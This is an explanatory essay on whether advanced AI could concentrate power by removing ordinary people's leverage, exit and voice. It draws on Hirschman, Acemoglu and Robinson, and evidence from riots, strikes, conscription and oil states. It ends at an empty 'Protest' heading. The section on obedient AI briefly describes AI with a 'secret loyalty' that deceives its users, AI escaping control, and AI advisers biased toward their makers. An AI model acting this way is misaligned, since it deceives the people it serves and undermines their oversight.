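# Could advanced AI leave most people with no way to check the powerful? Bargaining power, exit, voice and root-level access

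## What is being claimed, and what do the terms mean?

AI-enabled power concentration is the possibility that artificial intelligence lets a very small group of people make the decisions that matter for everyone else. Most writing on it dates from 2025 and 2026 and comes from AI governance researchers and people in the AI industry. Presidents, generals and owners of large firms need other people to staff offices, pay taxes, fight and buy goods, and people who are needed can make demands. If a few people controlled machines that did the office work, produced the income and fought, those demands would carry less weight. The strongest version of the claim is that most people would have no practical way left to stop what the powerful decide, even if the AI worked exactly as its controllers wanted.

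A *check* is anything that lets others stop, reverse or punish a decision of the powerful. A tenant who wins a lawsuit against a landlord over a withheld deposit has used one. *Leverage* is the loss that people can impose by withdrawing their work, taxes, custom or obedience, as a city's bus drivers can by striking on a workday morning. *Exit* means leaving a ruler, employer or supplier for an alternative good enough to make the threat of leaving credible, as when a customer moves an account to another bank. *Voice* means trying to change a decision by complaint, protest, organisation, litigation or voting, as parents do when they fill a council meeting to keep a school open. The economist Albert Hirschman made exit and voice a standard pair. *Dependence* is leverage seen from the side of the powerful, meaning how much they lose if the people they rule or employ stop cooperating. The *controlling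 group* is the people who decide what the most capable AI systems do, whether they sit in a company, a government or both.

### The argument in five premises

1. Ordinary people have limited the powerful largely because the powerful needed their cooperation as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials.
2. Advanced AI could supply that cooperation instead.
3. A few people could control the AI.
4. Exit and voice would weaken at the same time as leverage, so people could not fall back on one when another failed.
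5. Formal rules, such as constitutions, elections and court orders, do not hold for long without those supports.

If all five are true, most people could end up with no check on the controlling group.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for the first premise. They distinguish explicit controls over institutions, such as voting and consumer choice, from an implicit control that exists because economies and states run on human labour and thought, and so have to keep humans fed, schooled and more or less willing. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security services. The implicit control is hard to notice, they write, because nobody has ever seen a society without it. This may explain why people undervalue it, but it also means that the evidence for its importance has to come from partial cases, such as states that live on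 oil revenue and need few taxpayers.

*Extreme power concentration*, a profile by Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought for the careers-advice group 80,000 Hours, gives a sense of how many workers AI would have to replace. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. Anyone who wants to do something that large must currently persuade many people that it is at least acceptable. An AI workforce would remove the need to persuade them.

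AI in late 2026 can do much of this work, but far from all of it. The strongest models work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Progress has been slower in physical work, where robots still lag behind.

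Control by "a few" comes in degrees, and the argument does not require a single winner. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei considers a world in which several rival powers each have advanced AI and none can defeat the others. Each could still hold down its own population, which would have no comparable AI with which to resist, so a balance between the powerful may do little to protect anyone else. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies that might belong to such a controlling group, and his essay lists AI companies among the actors to worry about.

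The claim that all forms of influence weaken together distinguishes this argument from older complaints about automation. In the past, people who lost one form of influence usually kept another. A worker whose union collapsed still had a vote, and a dissident without a vote could emigrate or hope that conscripts would refuse to shoot. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such fallbacks may fail this time because the economy, the state and culture influence one another, so a loss in one spreads to the others. For example, companies that replace their workers have more money for lobbying, and the resulting policy helps them replace more workers.

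A constitutional lawyer would attack the fifth premise first. Amodei describes democracy as "backstopped" by the economy's need for the whole population, and fears that the social contract may stop working once that need goes. Hadshar, interviewed by Zershaaneh Qureshi for an 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026, adds that checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speeds, and that a group with a vast, fast AI workforce might bypass them. Both points are plausible, but neither shows that rules depend on leverage alone. Habit, professional ethics and a shared belief in what is legitimate also sustain rules, and AI need not destroy any of these.

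*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rightly argues that concentration of power alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts such disempowerment has to explain why the available means of correction would fail. The first three premises alone show only that most people would bargain from a weaker position.

### Why the argument assumes obedient AI

The danger that powerful people could use AI to escape any check differs from one often discussed in debates about AI risk, that AI systems will escape everyone's control and pursue their own goals. Amodei discusses the latter under a separate heading, "autonomy risks", and asks elsewhere in the essay what a dictator or a rogue company could do with AI that follows instructions. Hadshar likewise limits the profile to power held by humans, while acknowledging that many scenarios would involve both dangers. Kulveit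 and colleagues also include scenarios in which all humans, even the rich and government officials, lose influence because they have handed so many decisions to machines.

The two dangers share a logic. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) applies the reasoning about leverage to the AI itself. In its model, an AI that does not care about humans leaves them better off than their baseline only if their leverage over it exceeds the share of resources they need. One of the two sources of that leverage ends when the AI no longer needs humans. Replacing the AI with a small group of people gives a result close to the argument above.

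The remedies differ, however. Better methods for making AI obey would reduce the risk of escape but could make the other problem worse, since a reliable instrument is more useful to a would-be autocrat. Conversely, Hadshar notes that people who want to seize power may hesitate to use AI that might turn on them. "Obedient" here means obedient to the controlling group, which may not include the system's users. An AI with a *secret loyalty*, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group while appearing to serve its users, is obedient in this sense to whoever holds its loyalty, even though it disobeys its users.

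### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

Greater inequality is the mildest of the three, and it can leave political influence intact. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of American GDP, by Amodei's figures, and the federal government still broke up his company, Standard Oil, in 1911. Elon Musk's fortune, roughly $700 billion when Amodei wrote in January 2026, was already a larger share of the economy. The size of a fortune is a measure of inequality, but it doesn't settle whether a government could still act against the owner.

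Loss of political influence means that people's preferences no longer affect important decisions, although they may keep their vote and even grow richer. Hadshar described one version on the 80,000 Hours podcast, in which American elections continue and the candidate who promises the best material benefits wins. Voters go along with this because they are prospering, while a handful of oligarchs settle foreign policy, choose what to invest in and shape what people believe. These citizens have lost their say, but they might still be able to strike effectively, move to another country or count on soldiers refusing to fire on them.

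When those go too, people have lost every practical check. Hadshar's profile describes this end point, in which all economic and military activity is automated. People then have no valuable labour to withhold and no force to exert, so strikes and uprisings lose their power. People could still be rich if the controlling group allowed it, but they could do nothing if the group changed its mind. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish "relative" disempowerment, in which people keep their purchasing power but lose influence, from "absolute" disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Without any check, people could not stop the first from turning into the second.

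### Extreme power concentration, and three routes to it

Hadshar defines the extreme case as one in which a small number of people make all the important decisions about the future. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026), set three conditions: AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, the group uses it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the arrangement entrenches itself so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Their definition relies on a concept of power adapted from the sociologist Max Weber, the ability to secure the outcomes one favours, even when others resist. A working definition needs to combine Hadshar's focus on who decides with Stead and Hobbs's focus on whether anyone can undo the arrangement. *Extreme power concentration* is therefore a situation in which a very small group makes the important decisions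 and nobody outside it can overrule them.

The present is far from that. Hadshar's 80,000 Hours profile acknowledges that power is unevenly spread today, with over 800 million people living on less than $3 a day and almost six billion in countries without free and fair elections. Yet over two billion people live in electoral democracies, and no country earns more than about a quarter of world GDP, which is roughly the United States' share. No company earns as much as 1%. Walmart, the largest by revenue, took in $680 billion against a world GDP of $110 trillion, or about 0.6%, and even this overstates its share, because revenue includes the cost of the goods it buys in, which GDP does not count twice.

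Hadshar sees three routes from there to the extreme case. In the first, a group uses AI to seize existing institutions, perhaps with military systems loyal to one official. Taking over a single government would still fall short of extreme concentration, since no institution today makes all the important decisions. The second route is through economic forces. AI companies might come to supply most of a government's revenue, leaving it with little material reason to serve its voters, or one country or company might grow until its economy was larger than the rest of the world's combined. To outgrow the rest of the world, Hadshar reckons, the country or company would have to start with more than half of world GDP, about twice the largest country's share today, forgo gains from trade, and stop the technology from spreading.

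The third route is to interfere with what people can know, through secrecy about what AI can do, AI advisers whose answers favour their makers, persuasion aimed at individual legislators, or change too fast for anyone without the best systems to follow. Hadshar calls this the least studied of the three and doubts that it would be enough by itself. It matters mainly because it helps the other two, since people who cannot see power concentrating will not organise against it. The experts Hadshar consulted disagree about which route matters most.

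### How the argument took shape

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) contained an early version of the claim, warning that a totalitarian government with AI could control a population without the help of millions of willing officials. In January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues argued that people could lose influence step by step without anyone plotting to take it. In April, Drago and Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) compared future AI-rich states and companies to resource-rich states that neglect their citizens. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group could deliberately seize power without broad human support. Amodei told Axios in 2025 that the balance of power in a democracy depends on the average person having economic leverage. His January 2026 essay repeated the point and warned at greater length about the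 use of AI to seize power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes two of the gradual scenarios and points out that accounts of this kind assume uninterrupted technological progress.

A cruder version had meanwhile spread online as talk of a "permanent underclass", which Kyle Chayka described in The New Yorker as a joke that reflected a sincere fear about automation. The journalist Jasmine Sun (2026) set out the theory behind the joke in *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?* (first published in The New York Times on 30 April under another headline). According to this theory, people have a limited time to build wealth before AI and robots can fully replace human labour. After that, everyone stays in their class position, the rich with machines to do their bidding and the rest on welfare. Sun reported that most economists and AI experts do not expect this, but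 that many people in the industry believe ordinary workers will lose economic leverage. An evaluator at OpenAI told Sun that the company's models had a win rate above 80% against human professionals on a test covering 44 occupations. In a May follow-up, *notes on AI, labor, and China*, Sun cautioned that such tests measure narrow tasks and miss much of what a job involves.

City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"* (2026) gave the sharpest reply. It argues that human wants have no limit, so labour freed by machines will find other uses, as it always has. It also argues that the real danger is the proposed remedy, because a universal basic income funded by AI would pay people to stay out of work and so create the underclass it was meant to prevent. Sun's follow-up answered the first point while responding to a similar argument from the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.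 It argued that more demand for goods means more demand for workers only while production still needs them, and that AI may learn new tasks faster than workers can retrain.

Most of this dispute is about jobs and income, and so about inequality, but it also bears on the second premise of the larger argument. If City Journal is right that displaced workers will always find other productive work, that premise is doubtful, at least for workers. If it is wrong, a basic income could replace lost wages without restoring workers' power to withhold their labor. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Sun that society could instead expand well-paid human work in fields such as teaching and nursing, which Sun describes as a way to preserve individual leverage along with income. The amount of leverage would depend on who suffers when the work stops. A strike by teaching assistants hurts pupils and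 parents, but it might hardly affect a controlling group that drew its revenue and security from machines.

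## Why do the powerful ever give way to people with less power?

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Albert Hirschman asked when people leave (exit) and when they complain (voice) if a firm, club or government starts to serve them badly. Hirschman thought economists had neglected voice and political scientists had neglected exit. He used "loyalty" to mean the attachment that leads some people to stay and complain when they could leave.

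*Exit, Voice, and the State* (Hirschman, 1978) recovered an eighteenth-century explanation of why rulers restrain themselves, which is that people can move money out of a king's reach but cannot move land. Montesquieu believed that rulers had been compelled to govern more wisely than they intended by the bill of exchange, a written order to pay that let merchants send wealth abroad without a trace. Adam Smith expected owners of capital to take it elsewhere if tax inspectors became too inquisitive. Hirschman was less optimistic about modern capital flight, because rich people also use it to block taxes and social reforms. Exit gives no power to the many people who are unable to leave.

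Rulers can also stop people from leaving. Ireland and East Germany both lost so many people in the 1950s that their governments became alarmed. Ireland adopted an economic plan in 1958 to give people a reason to stay, while East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961.

### When a threat to leave works

Hirschman never stated exactly when a government gives way to such a threat. Clark, Golder and Golder (2017), in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, turned the idea into a game with two players. The government has just taken something worth 1 from a citizen, perhaps by raising a tax. The citizen can respond in three ways:

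- She can leave, which is worth E to her. The government keeps the 1.
- She can accept the loss, which leaves her with 0. The government keeps the 1 and also gets L, the value to it of her continued cooperation.
- She can protest, at a cost of c. If the government gives the benefit back, she has 1 − c and it has L. If it ignores her, she must choose between leaving and accepting, now poorer by c.

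A person can exit in this game by working less, moving her savings or voting for another party, as well as by emigrating, so exit includes much of what gives people leverage. L measures how much the government depends on her.

Solving the game starts at the end, with the citizen's choice after the government has ignored her protest. She has lost c whatever she does next, so she leaves if E is above 0 and stays otherwise. If the government expects her to stay, it gets 1 + L by ignoring her and only L by giving way, so it ignores her however much it values her cooperation. If it expects her to leave, it gets 1 by ignoring her and L by giving way. It therefore gives way only when E is above 0 and L is above 1, meaning that she is able to leave and the government values her cooperation more than what it took.

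When E = 0.3, c = 0.2 and L = 2, the government would rather give back the benefit, worth 1, than lose her cooperation, worth 2. Her protest succeeds and she ends up with 0.8, compared with 0.3 for leaving and nothing for accepting the loss. If L falls to 0.5, the government would ignore her. Protesting before she left would reduce her 0.3 to 0.1, so she leaves at once. If E also falls, to −0.1, she accepts the loss in silence. She would stay silent even if L returned to 2, because a government that expects her to stay can keep both the benefit and her cooperation.

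Repression works by raising c. With E = 0.3 and L = 2, the government would give in if she protested. But if c rises to 0.8, even a successful protest would bring her only 0.2, which is less than E, so she leaves without protesting.

This bears on the claim that AI would weaken every form of influence at once. In the game, a fall in L alone makes protest useless, even if protesting stays easy and leaving stays attractive. The citizen with E = 0.3 can still leave, but she can no longer change what the government does. If the game represents politics fairly, people who lose their leverage can't fall back on voice as a separate safeguard.

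However, L describes one government's dependence on one group, so it can be high for some people and low for others. Clark and colleagues cite Mexico between 1876 and 1929, where governments looked after industries that relied on sophisticated technology and skilled people but preyed on the general population. A controlling group that needed chip engineers and nobody else might treat them very well.

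### Why silence is hard to interpret

A citizen who does not protest may be content, may know that protest would fail, or may be so powerful that she has nothing to protest about. In an extended version of the game, Clark and colleagues let the government decide at the start whether to take the benefit. A government that depends on a citizen who could leave does not take it, because it expects that it would have to give the benefit back or lose her. The Wallenberg family, which reportedly controlled 40% of the Swedish stock market in the late 1990s, has the motto *Esse non videri*, "To be, not to be seen".

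In Clark and colleagues' interpretation, East Germany's Communist Party had always depended on its citizens but could ignore them while they were trapped. Because the citizens were quiet, observers wrongly thought the regime was stable and didn't need their support. Then Hungary opened its border with Austria in May 1989, East Germans had a way out again, and crowds filled the streets of Leipzig and East Berlin. The Party gave way and opened the Wall.

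If a government cannot tell who is able to leave, it may give way to some people who threaten to leave but can't. They would lose this advantage if the government knew more about them.

Leonard Schoppa, in *Taking Voice Seriously*, objects that having no way out can make people stronger, because it gives them more reason to organise. If a dictator raises the price of water fivefold, people have reason to protest because they cannot do without it, and once a few do, others may expect the crowd to grow and join it. Rulers also learn from protest, for example how high a tax can go before farmers have to eat their seed corn. The basic game assumes that people have already organised and that everyone knows the payoffs, so it leaves out both effects.

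Schoppa's objection gives good reason to doubt that all influence comes from being able to leave, but less reason to think that people can influence a ruler who does not need them. The ruler in these examples wants to know how close farmers are to ruin because he taxes the harvest, and he fears a water riot because it might overthrow him.

### Why a promise is not enough

A government that needs people today may not need them tomorrow, and people know this, so they have reason to doubt its promises. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) use this problem to explain why nineteenth-century elites gave the vote to poorer people who would use it to tax them. They argue that the elites feared revolution and could not prevent it with promises. Earl Grey, introducing electoral reform to the British Parliament as prime minister in 1831, said its principle was "to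 prevent the necessity of revolution".

In their model, a rich minority sets the taxes. The poor majority can overthrow it, but only at certain times, perhaps after a slump or a lost war. While the danger lasts, the rich can prevent a revolt by giving the poor money. Once the danger passes, they have no reason to keep paying.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a poor household would get 10 a year from generous transfers and 5 a year after a revolution, which destroys much of the wealth it seizes. If revolt is possible in one year out of ten, the rich will pay in about one year out of ten, so their promise is worth about 1 a year over the long run. The household does better by revolting while it can. If the poor get the vote, they set the taxes themselves and the household gets 10 every year, which prevents the revolt. The rich dislike the taxes but grant the vote because they would lose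 everything in a revolution.

If revolt is possible in nine years out of ten, the promise is worth about 9 a year, and the rich can pay and keep power. People who can nearly always revolt may therefore get money but not the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest this is why nineteenth-century Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, built a welfare state while an oligarchy went on governing.

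Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) corrected the paper's formal result in *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction*, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) comments on that correction. The sharp dividing line between rare and frequent threats therefore deserves less trust than the reasoning behind it.

The vote solves the problem only if the rich cannot take it back, which the original model assumes. *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2001) drops that assumption. The rich can stage a coup, though they lose some income to the disorder, and they may do so if democratic taxes would cost them more. The poor would like to prevent a coup by promising low taxes, but the rich have no more reason to believe them than the poor had to believe the rich. Argentina's universal male suffrage took effect in 1912, and coups ended democracy there in 1930, 1955 and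 1976.

Now suppose that the poor permanently lose the ability to revolt. The rich no longer gain any safety from letting them vote, but they still pay the taxes that come with it. The vote is then protected by the damage a coup would do to the rich through strikes, idle factories and officials who refuse to serve. Most of that damage depends on the rich needing other people. If revolt became impossible because people were no longer needed, a coup would also do the rich less damage.

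The greater wealth of free societies may not be enough to make rulers keep the bargain. In explaining the economics prize for Acemoglu, Robinson and Simon Johnson, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) concluded from their theoretical work that rulers sometimes choose institutions that leave society as a whole worse off, because those institutions let them take more for themselves.

Acemoglu and Robinson's later work focuses more on a continuing contest between the state and society than on single bargains. Their book *The Narrow Corridor* (2019) popularised the idea, and *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?* (Acemoglu and Robinson 2022) formalised it. Elites build up the state's capacity to tax, administer and control, while citizens build up their capacity to organise. When the two are roughly matched, each side's gains push the other to build more capacity, and both end up strong, as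 in Switzerland. If elites start well ahead, they come to dominate, as in Prussia, and if society starts well ahead, hardly any state develops, as in Montenegro.

Once the state or society has some capacity, adding more is easier, so a lead tends to grow, and a despotic state becomes harder to escape the longer it lasts. For the same reason, a sudden gain in the state's power could bring a weak state into balance with its society or push a balanced country into despotism. AI controlled by a few would be such a gain. On this theory, its effect would depend on how evenly matched the two sides were beforehand and on whether citizens' capacity to organise kept pace.

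### What the models leave out

The rulers in these models take whatever they can get away with. They have no conscience or religion, and they never obey a law out of habit. Real rulers often have scruples, and many want people to see their rule as legitimate.

The game has some room for this last motive, because Clark and colleagues count "legitimacy" among the things a loyal citizen supplies. A ruler who gains nothing from people's work might still value their approval at 1.2. If people were free to withhold it, they could protect a benefit worth 1 but not one worth 2. However, he might be satisfied with the approval of his friends.

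People with no leverage provide the best evidence that such motives can be enough even when the powerful don't depend on those they help. Infants and people with severe disabilities cannot strike, yet many countries spend heavily on their care. Women's suffrage is a closer political parallel. British men held the vote and extended it to women in stages, finishing in 1928. Acemoglu and Robinson themselves attribute this mostly to changed attitudes, since the suffragettes, though they bombed railway stations, never seriously threatened revolution.

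Rights may also last after the powerful stop depending on everyone else, even if that dependence was needed to win them. Oil money makes a government less dependent on its taxpayers, but Clark and colleagues point out that it has not undermined democracy in Norway or Canada, where democratic institutions were entrenched before the money arrived.

Acemoglu and Robinson reply that changed values explain cheap concessions better than expensive ones. Conviction could be enough to win votes for women, which did not move much money from the rich to the poor, but votes for poor men threatened to move a great deal. Enlightenment ideas had spread across Europe by the early nineteenth century, yet the elites of Germany and Sweden accepted full democracy only at the end of the First World War, amid severe unrest. This timing supports their view, but the evidence comes from a handful of countries and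 does not rule out that ideas helped to produce the unrest.

Norms usually restrain rulers through other people. A court order stops a president because officials, police and soldiers treat it as binding. Once Norway had oil, its government needed its citizens' taxes less, but it still needed Norwegians to run its ministries and serve in its army. Norms also help people act together against a ruler. *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?*, by Acemoglu and Robinson, draws on the political scientist Elisabeth Wood's study of the civil war in El Salvador, in which she traced collective action to moral commitment and to defiance of long-resented authorities. Such beliefs help people judge when to withhold their cooperation and make them willing to suffer for it.

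If a controlling group needed nobody's cooperation, the only norms that could still restrain it would be its own. Those norms might restrain it for a long time, since people brought up to respect elections do not abandon that habit as soon as they safely can. Members of the group might also restrain one another. But a small group can change its mind quickly, or pass its position to successors who never shared its scruples, so its good will would not be a check on its power.

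## Does history show that people win rights because they are needed?

Being needed and being feared are different sources of influence. Striking miners hurt the powerful by withholding work, while a rioter can burn a barn even if nobody wants to employ him. Most statistical research on how ordinary people got the vote is about fear, because economists designed it to test Acemoglu and Robinson's theory that elites shared power to avoid revolution. The evidence on whether people win rights by being needed is less direct, and comes from workers, conscripts and taxpayers.

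### Votes and the fear of revolt

The threat of revolution is hard to measure because no revolution happens when the threat works. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, therefore used revolutions in other countries as a substitute measure. When Parisians overthrew their king, for example, elites in London had reason to worry about their own subjects. Aidt and Jensen recorded 42 revolutionary events in Europe between 1820 and 1938 and based their main analysis on 16 major ones. They tracked the share of men who could vote in 12 Western European countries and, in a wider group of 21 countries, the years in which governments gave the vote to new social classes.

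Each additional revolution in Europe was associated with a rise of about two percentage points in the share of men who could vote in other countries, and with 75% higher odds of a reform there. If the chance of reform in an ordinary year was 10%, 75% higher odds would make it about 16%. The link was stronger in countries close to the revolution in distance or language, according to Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, which also reports a similar link in sub-Saharan Africa between 1990 and 2007.

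Liberal ideas might have caused both the revolutions and the reforms. To check, Aidt and Jensen counted influential liberal writers from each country, at home or in exile. The counts had no statistically significant effect, and reforms were still linked to revolutions. A harder problem is that revolutions cluster in years such as 1848, when much else was happening across Europe. Once the analysis allows for anything that affected all countries in a given year, the result depends on whether countries nearer to a revolution reformed more than distant ones. They did, but some of these estimates are less certain.

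Fear of revolution does not always lead to reform. In Aidt and Jensen's version of the theory, elites who learn of a revolution abroad extend the vote only if they would lose more by repressing people than by sharing power. If they would lose little through repression, they respond to the same news by repressing.

Rural riots preceded Britain's Great Reform Act of 1832. Between August 1830 and the spring of 1831, farm labourers in southern and eastern England burned haystacks, smashed threshing machines and sent threatening letters signed "Captain Swing". Most of the riots fell between two general elections, the second of which was in effect a referendum on reform. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, mapped 2,818 of these riots and counted how many took place within 10 km of each of England's 244 constituencies.

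Each extra riot nearby raised the share of seats won by pro-reform politicians, mostly Whigs, by 0.47 percentage points. Riots 50 to 75 km away had no clear effect. The riots also did not predict the result of the 1830 election, which is reassuring because most of them happened after it. Across England, the reformers' share rose from 42.9% to 56.6%. Aidt and Franck attribute about half of this increase to the riots, but their estimate that the riots raised the share to 48.1% accounts for closer to two-fifths. Their other methods give effects two to five times as large, enough to explain the whole increase.

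The rioters did not get the vote. Troops put down the riots, and the act enfranchised people with more property, raising the electorate from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%. The labourers had frightened voters into supporting a reform that benefited other people. Their case also fits poorly with the idea that influence comes from being needed, because they could still set fires even as machines made their work less necessary.

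Members of Parliament seem to have reacted differently from voters. *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (Aidt and Franck, 2019) studied the vote of March 1831, when the Commons approved the bill by 302 to 301. Peaceful campaigning and mass support for reform were important, and some members backed the bill because their counties stood to gain seats. Urban violence had some influence, but rural violence did not.

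### Did elites have reasons of their own?

Elites might also have widened the vote because they expected to benefit. Lizzeri and Persico argue in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004) that a small electorate encouraged politicians to buy support with favours. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a politician has 1,000 to spend and needs a majority. With 100 voters, the politician can offer 51 of them about 20 each. With 10,000 voters, a bare majority would get only about 0.2 each, so a sewer that benefits the whole town becomes a better way to win. Members of the elite who received no favours could therefore gain from a larger electorate.

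Britain's public spending fits this account fairly well. Local government's share of government spending rose from 17% in 1790 to 41% in 1890, and much of the increase went on sewers, clean water and paved roads. Spending on poor relief was 2% of GDP in 1820 but under 1% for most of the rest of the century, which is odd if the main purpose of reform was to transfer money to the poor. Elites had good reason to want sanitation, because epidemics that began in London's poor East End spread to the wealthy west. Life expectancy in large provincial cities was 29 years in the 1830s, and cholera killed 32,000 people in 1831–32.

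Lizzeri and Persico accept that fear of revolution may also have mattered, and present their model as a complement to that theory. The model can work even if voteless people have no power over the elite, but only if the elite want something that a wider electorate would help to provide. In Victorian cities, the rich wanted protection from diseases they could catch from the poor, and later perhaps industrialists also wanted schools to train their workers. A controlling group that lived apart from everyone else and employed hardly anyone would lack both motives.

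Evidence from outside Britain suggests that working men won the vote because elites feared revolution. Adam Przeworski's *Conquered or Granted?*, which uses data from the whole world since representative institutions began, concludes that elites extended the vote to poorer classes in response to revolutionary threats. Women seem to have gained the vote through electoral competition, as parties that already represented the poor looked for more votes. If so, women benefited from competition that the earlier threats had made possible. *Reforming to Survive*, by Rasmussen and Knutsen, attributes shorter working hours and new social benefits after 1917 to elites' fear that the Russian Revolution would spread.

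### Workers

Strikes are the most direct test of whether being needed brings rights, because strikers impose losses simply by stopping work. They provide only weak evidence that it does. A 2007 study by Kim linked strikes to franchise reform in 12 Western European countries between 1880 and the Second World War, but Aidt and Jensen point out that the link disappears after controlling for lasting differences between countries or for events that affected them all.

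The evidence from protest movements is stronger. *Who Revolts?*, which Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig summarise in *We checked 100 years of protests in 150 countries* (2019), records which social group dominated each major mass protest movement between 1900 and 2006. Movements dominated by industrial workers led to democracy more often than any other kind, and more often than having no mass movement. The evidence for the urban middle classes was weaker, and movements dominated by peasants rarely brought democratic reform. The pattern was clearer in urban societies than in rural ones.

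Peasants were often numerous and had plenty to be angry about, so numbers and anger alone cannot explain the difference. In *The Pillars of Protest*, a report for Norway's aid agency, Dahl, Gjerløw and Rudolfsen point out that subsistence farmers matter little to a regime's economy, while industrial workers can bring much of it to a halt. But workers also differ from peasants in what they want and how they fight. Since 1946, 44% of campaigns with workers had a democratic ideology, compared with 30% of those with peasants. Workers also have unions to help them organise, and their campaigns are less often violent.

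Students produce little while they study, yet Dahl and colleagues cite research by Dahlum finding that student movements are more likely to succeed, because they tend to be nonviolent. This suggests that people can influence a regime without being economically important to it, although a government may still need students as future engineers and officials.

Being needed is also not enough to win rights. Cotton growers in the American South depended on enslaved people, who had almost no legal rights. Enslaved people had little leverage because they faced whipping or death if they refused to work.

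In rich democracies, workers' leverage has declined without advanced AI. Union membership in the American private sector fell from about 35% of workers in the mid-twentieth century to under 6%. *Labor Unions Are Not the "Bulwark of Democracy"* (Ahlquist and Ntounias, 2026) examines 11 cases since 2000 in which elected governments weakened democracy. Existing unions did not play a key role in resisting any of them, and in Poland unions joined the coalition that supported the government. In the 2024 American and 2025 German elections, blue-collar union members were as willing as other blue-collar workers to vote for openly antidemocratic candidates or parties.

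Ahlquist and Ntounias argue that many unions now rely on legal privileges they won when they were stronger. A hostile government can withdraw these privileges, which gives unions a reason to cooperate with it. This is some evidence that rights become less secure once the leverage behind them is gone. But strikes can still matter. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, the country's union confederation worked with parties and civic groups to call a general strike within hours, and the attempt to impose martial law failed.

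### Soldiers

Armies that need millions of men give ordinary people bargaining power. Aidt and Jensen found some evidence that war led governments to extend the vote, separately from the effect of revolutions. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), the fullest study of what mass armies did for people without wealth, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage traced taxes on high incomes and inheritances in 20 countries over two centuries. They found that the big increases came when countries mobilised mass armies, above all in the First World War. The top rate of American income tax rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918. Countries that stayed out of the war raised their top rates much less. Extending the vote had little effect on these taxes by itself.

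Scheve and Stasavage explain this through fairness. If the state forced poor men to risk their lives while factory owners profited from the war, people could argue that it should conscript wealth as well. The argument had force because the state was asking so much of so many people, though Scheve and Stasavage's explanation does not depend on soldiers threatening to refuse to fight.

They also argue that precise weapons ended the era of mass armies by reducing the need for large numbers of soldiers. The United States stopped drafting men in 1973, and its top income tax rate fell from 70% in 1980 to 28% in 1988. Competition for mobile capital and changed economic ideas may explain much of that fall. Still, Americans kept the vote after the army stopped needing most of them. Taking it away would have required a far more drastic break with the constitution than changing tax rates, which a single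 budget can do.

### Oil states

Oil-rich countries are the closest example of what happens when a government can do without its citizens' taxes. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, even after allowing for differences such as income. Ross suggested three causes. Governments with oil could keep taxes low and spend generously, which weakened demands for a say in government. They could also pay for larger security forces. Finally, oil wealth could arrive without the education and skilled jobs that help people organise.

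Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo reached the opposite result in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They followed countries over time, in some cases from 1800, to test whether each became less democratic as it relied more on oil and minerals. They found no such long-run effect and, if anything, a slight tendency towards more democracy.

The studies disagree partly because they make different comparisons. Saudi Arabia is an autocracy with oil and Denmark is a democracy with much less, but the two countries also differ in religion, history and neighbours, any of which might explain the contrast. Comparing Saudi Arabia with its own past removes those lasting differences. But the country was a monarchy before it had oil and still is, so this comparison would show no change even if oil had prevented a democracy from emerging. Haber and Menaldo tried to deal with this by also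 comparing oil producers with countries in the same region that lacked such resources.

Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014), using Haber and Menaldo's own data. They concluded that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the period before the 1970s, but that oil had clearly hindered transitions to democracy since about 1980. Until the 1970s, foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised the industry and collected the money themselves. If oil had no effect for 180 years and a large one for the next 26, an analysis that assumed a constant effect could easily miss the later effect.

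Andersen and Ross's explanation is more convincing because it accounts for both sets of results. It also makes the claim more specific, since oil freed rulers from dependence on taxpayers only once the rulers controlled the revenue.

By the time Norway found its large offshore oil fields in 1969, it had a constitution dating from 1814, and women had been able to vote since 1913. Its parties, courts and newspapers could argue about the money before any leader could use it to avoid answering to them. The state put much of the revenue into a fund with public accounts and kept taxing its citizens heavily. In the Gulf monarchies, ruling families received oil money while they were still building their states, and used it to pay for the ministries and armies through which they governed. Norway does not contradict Andersen and Ross's finding, which concerns countries that were not yet democracies.

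Early institutions don't explain everything, though. Venezuela was already a major oil producer when it became a democracy in 1958, and that democracy lasted four decades. It then broke down under Hugo Chávez and Nicolás Maduro, whose governments controlled the national oil company.

### Protest

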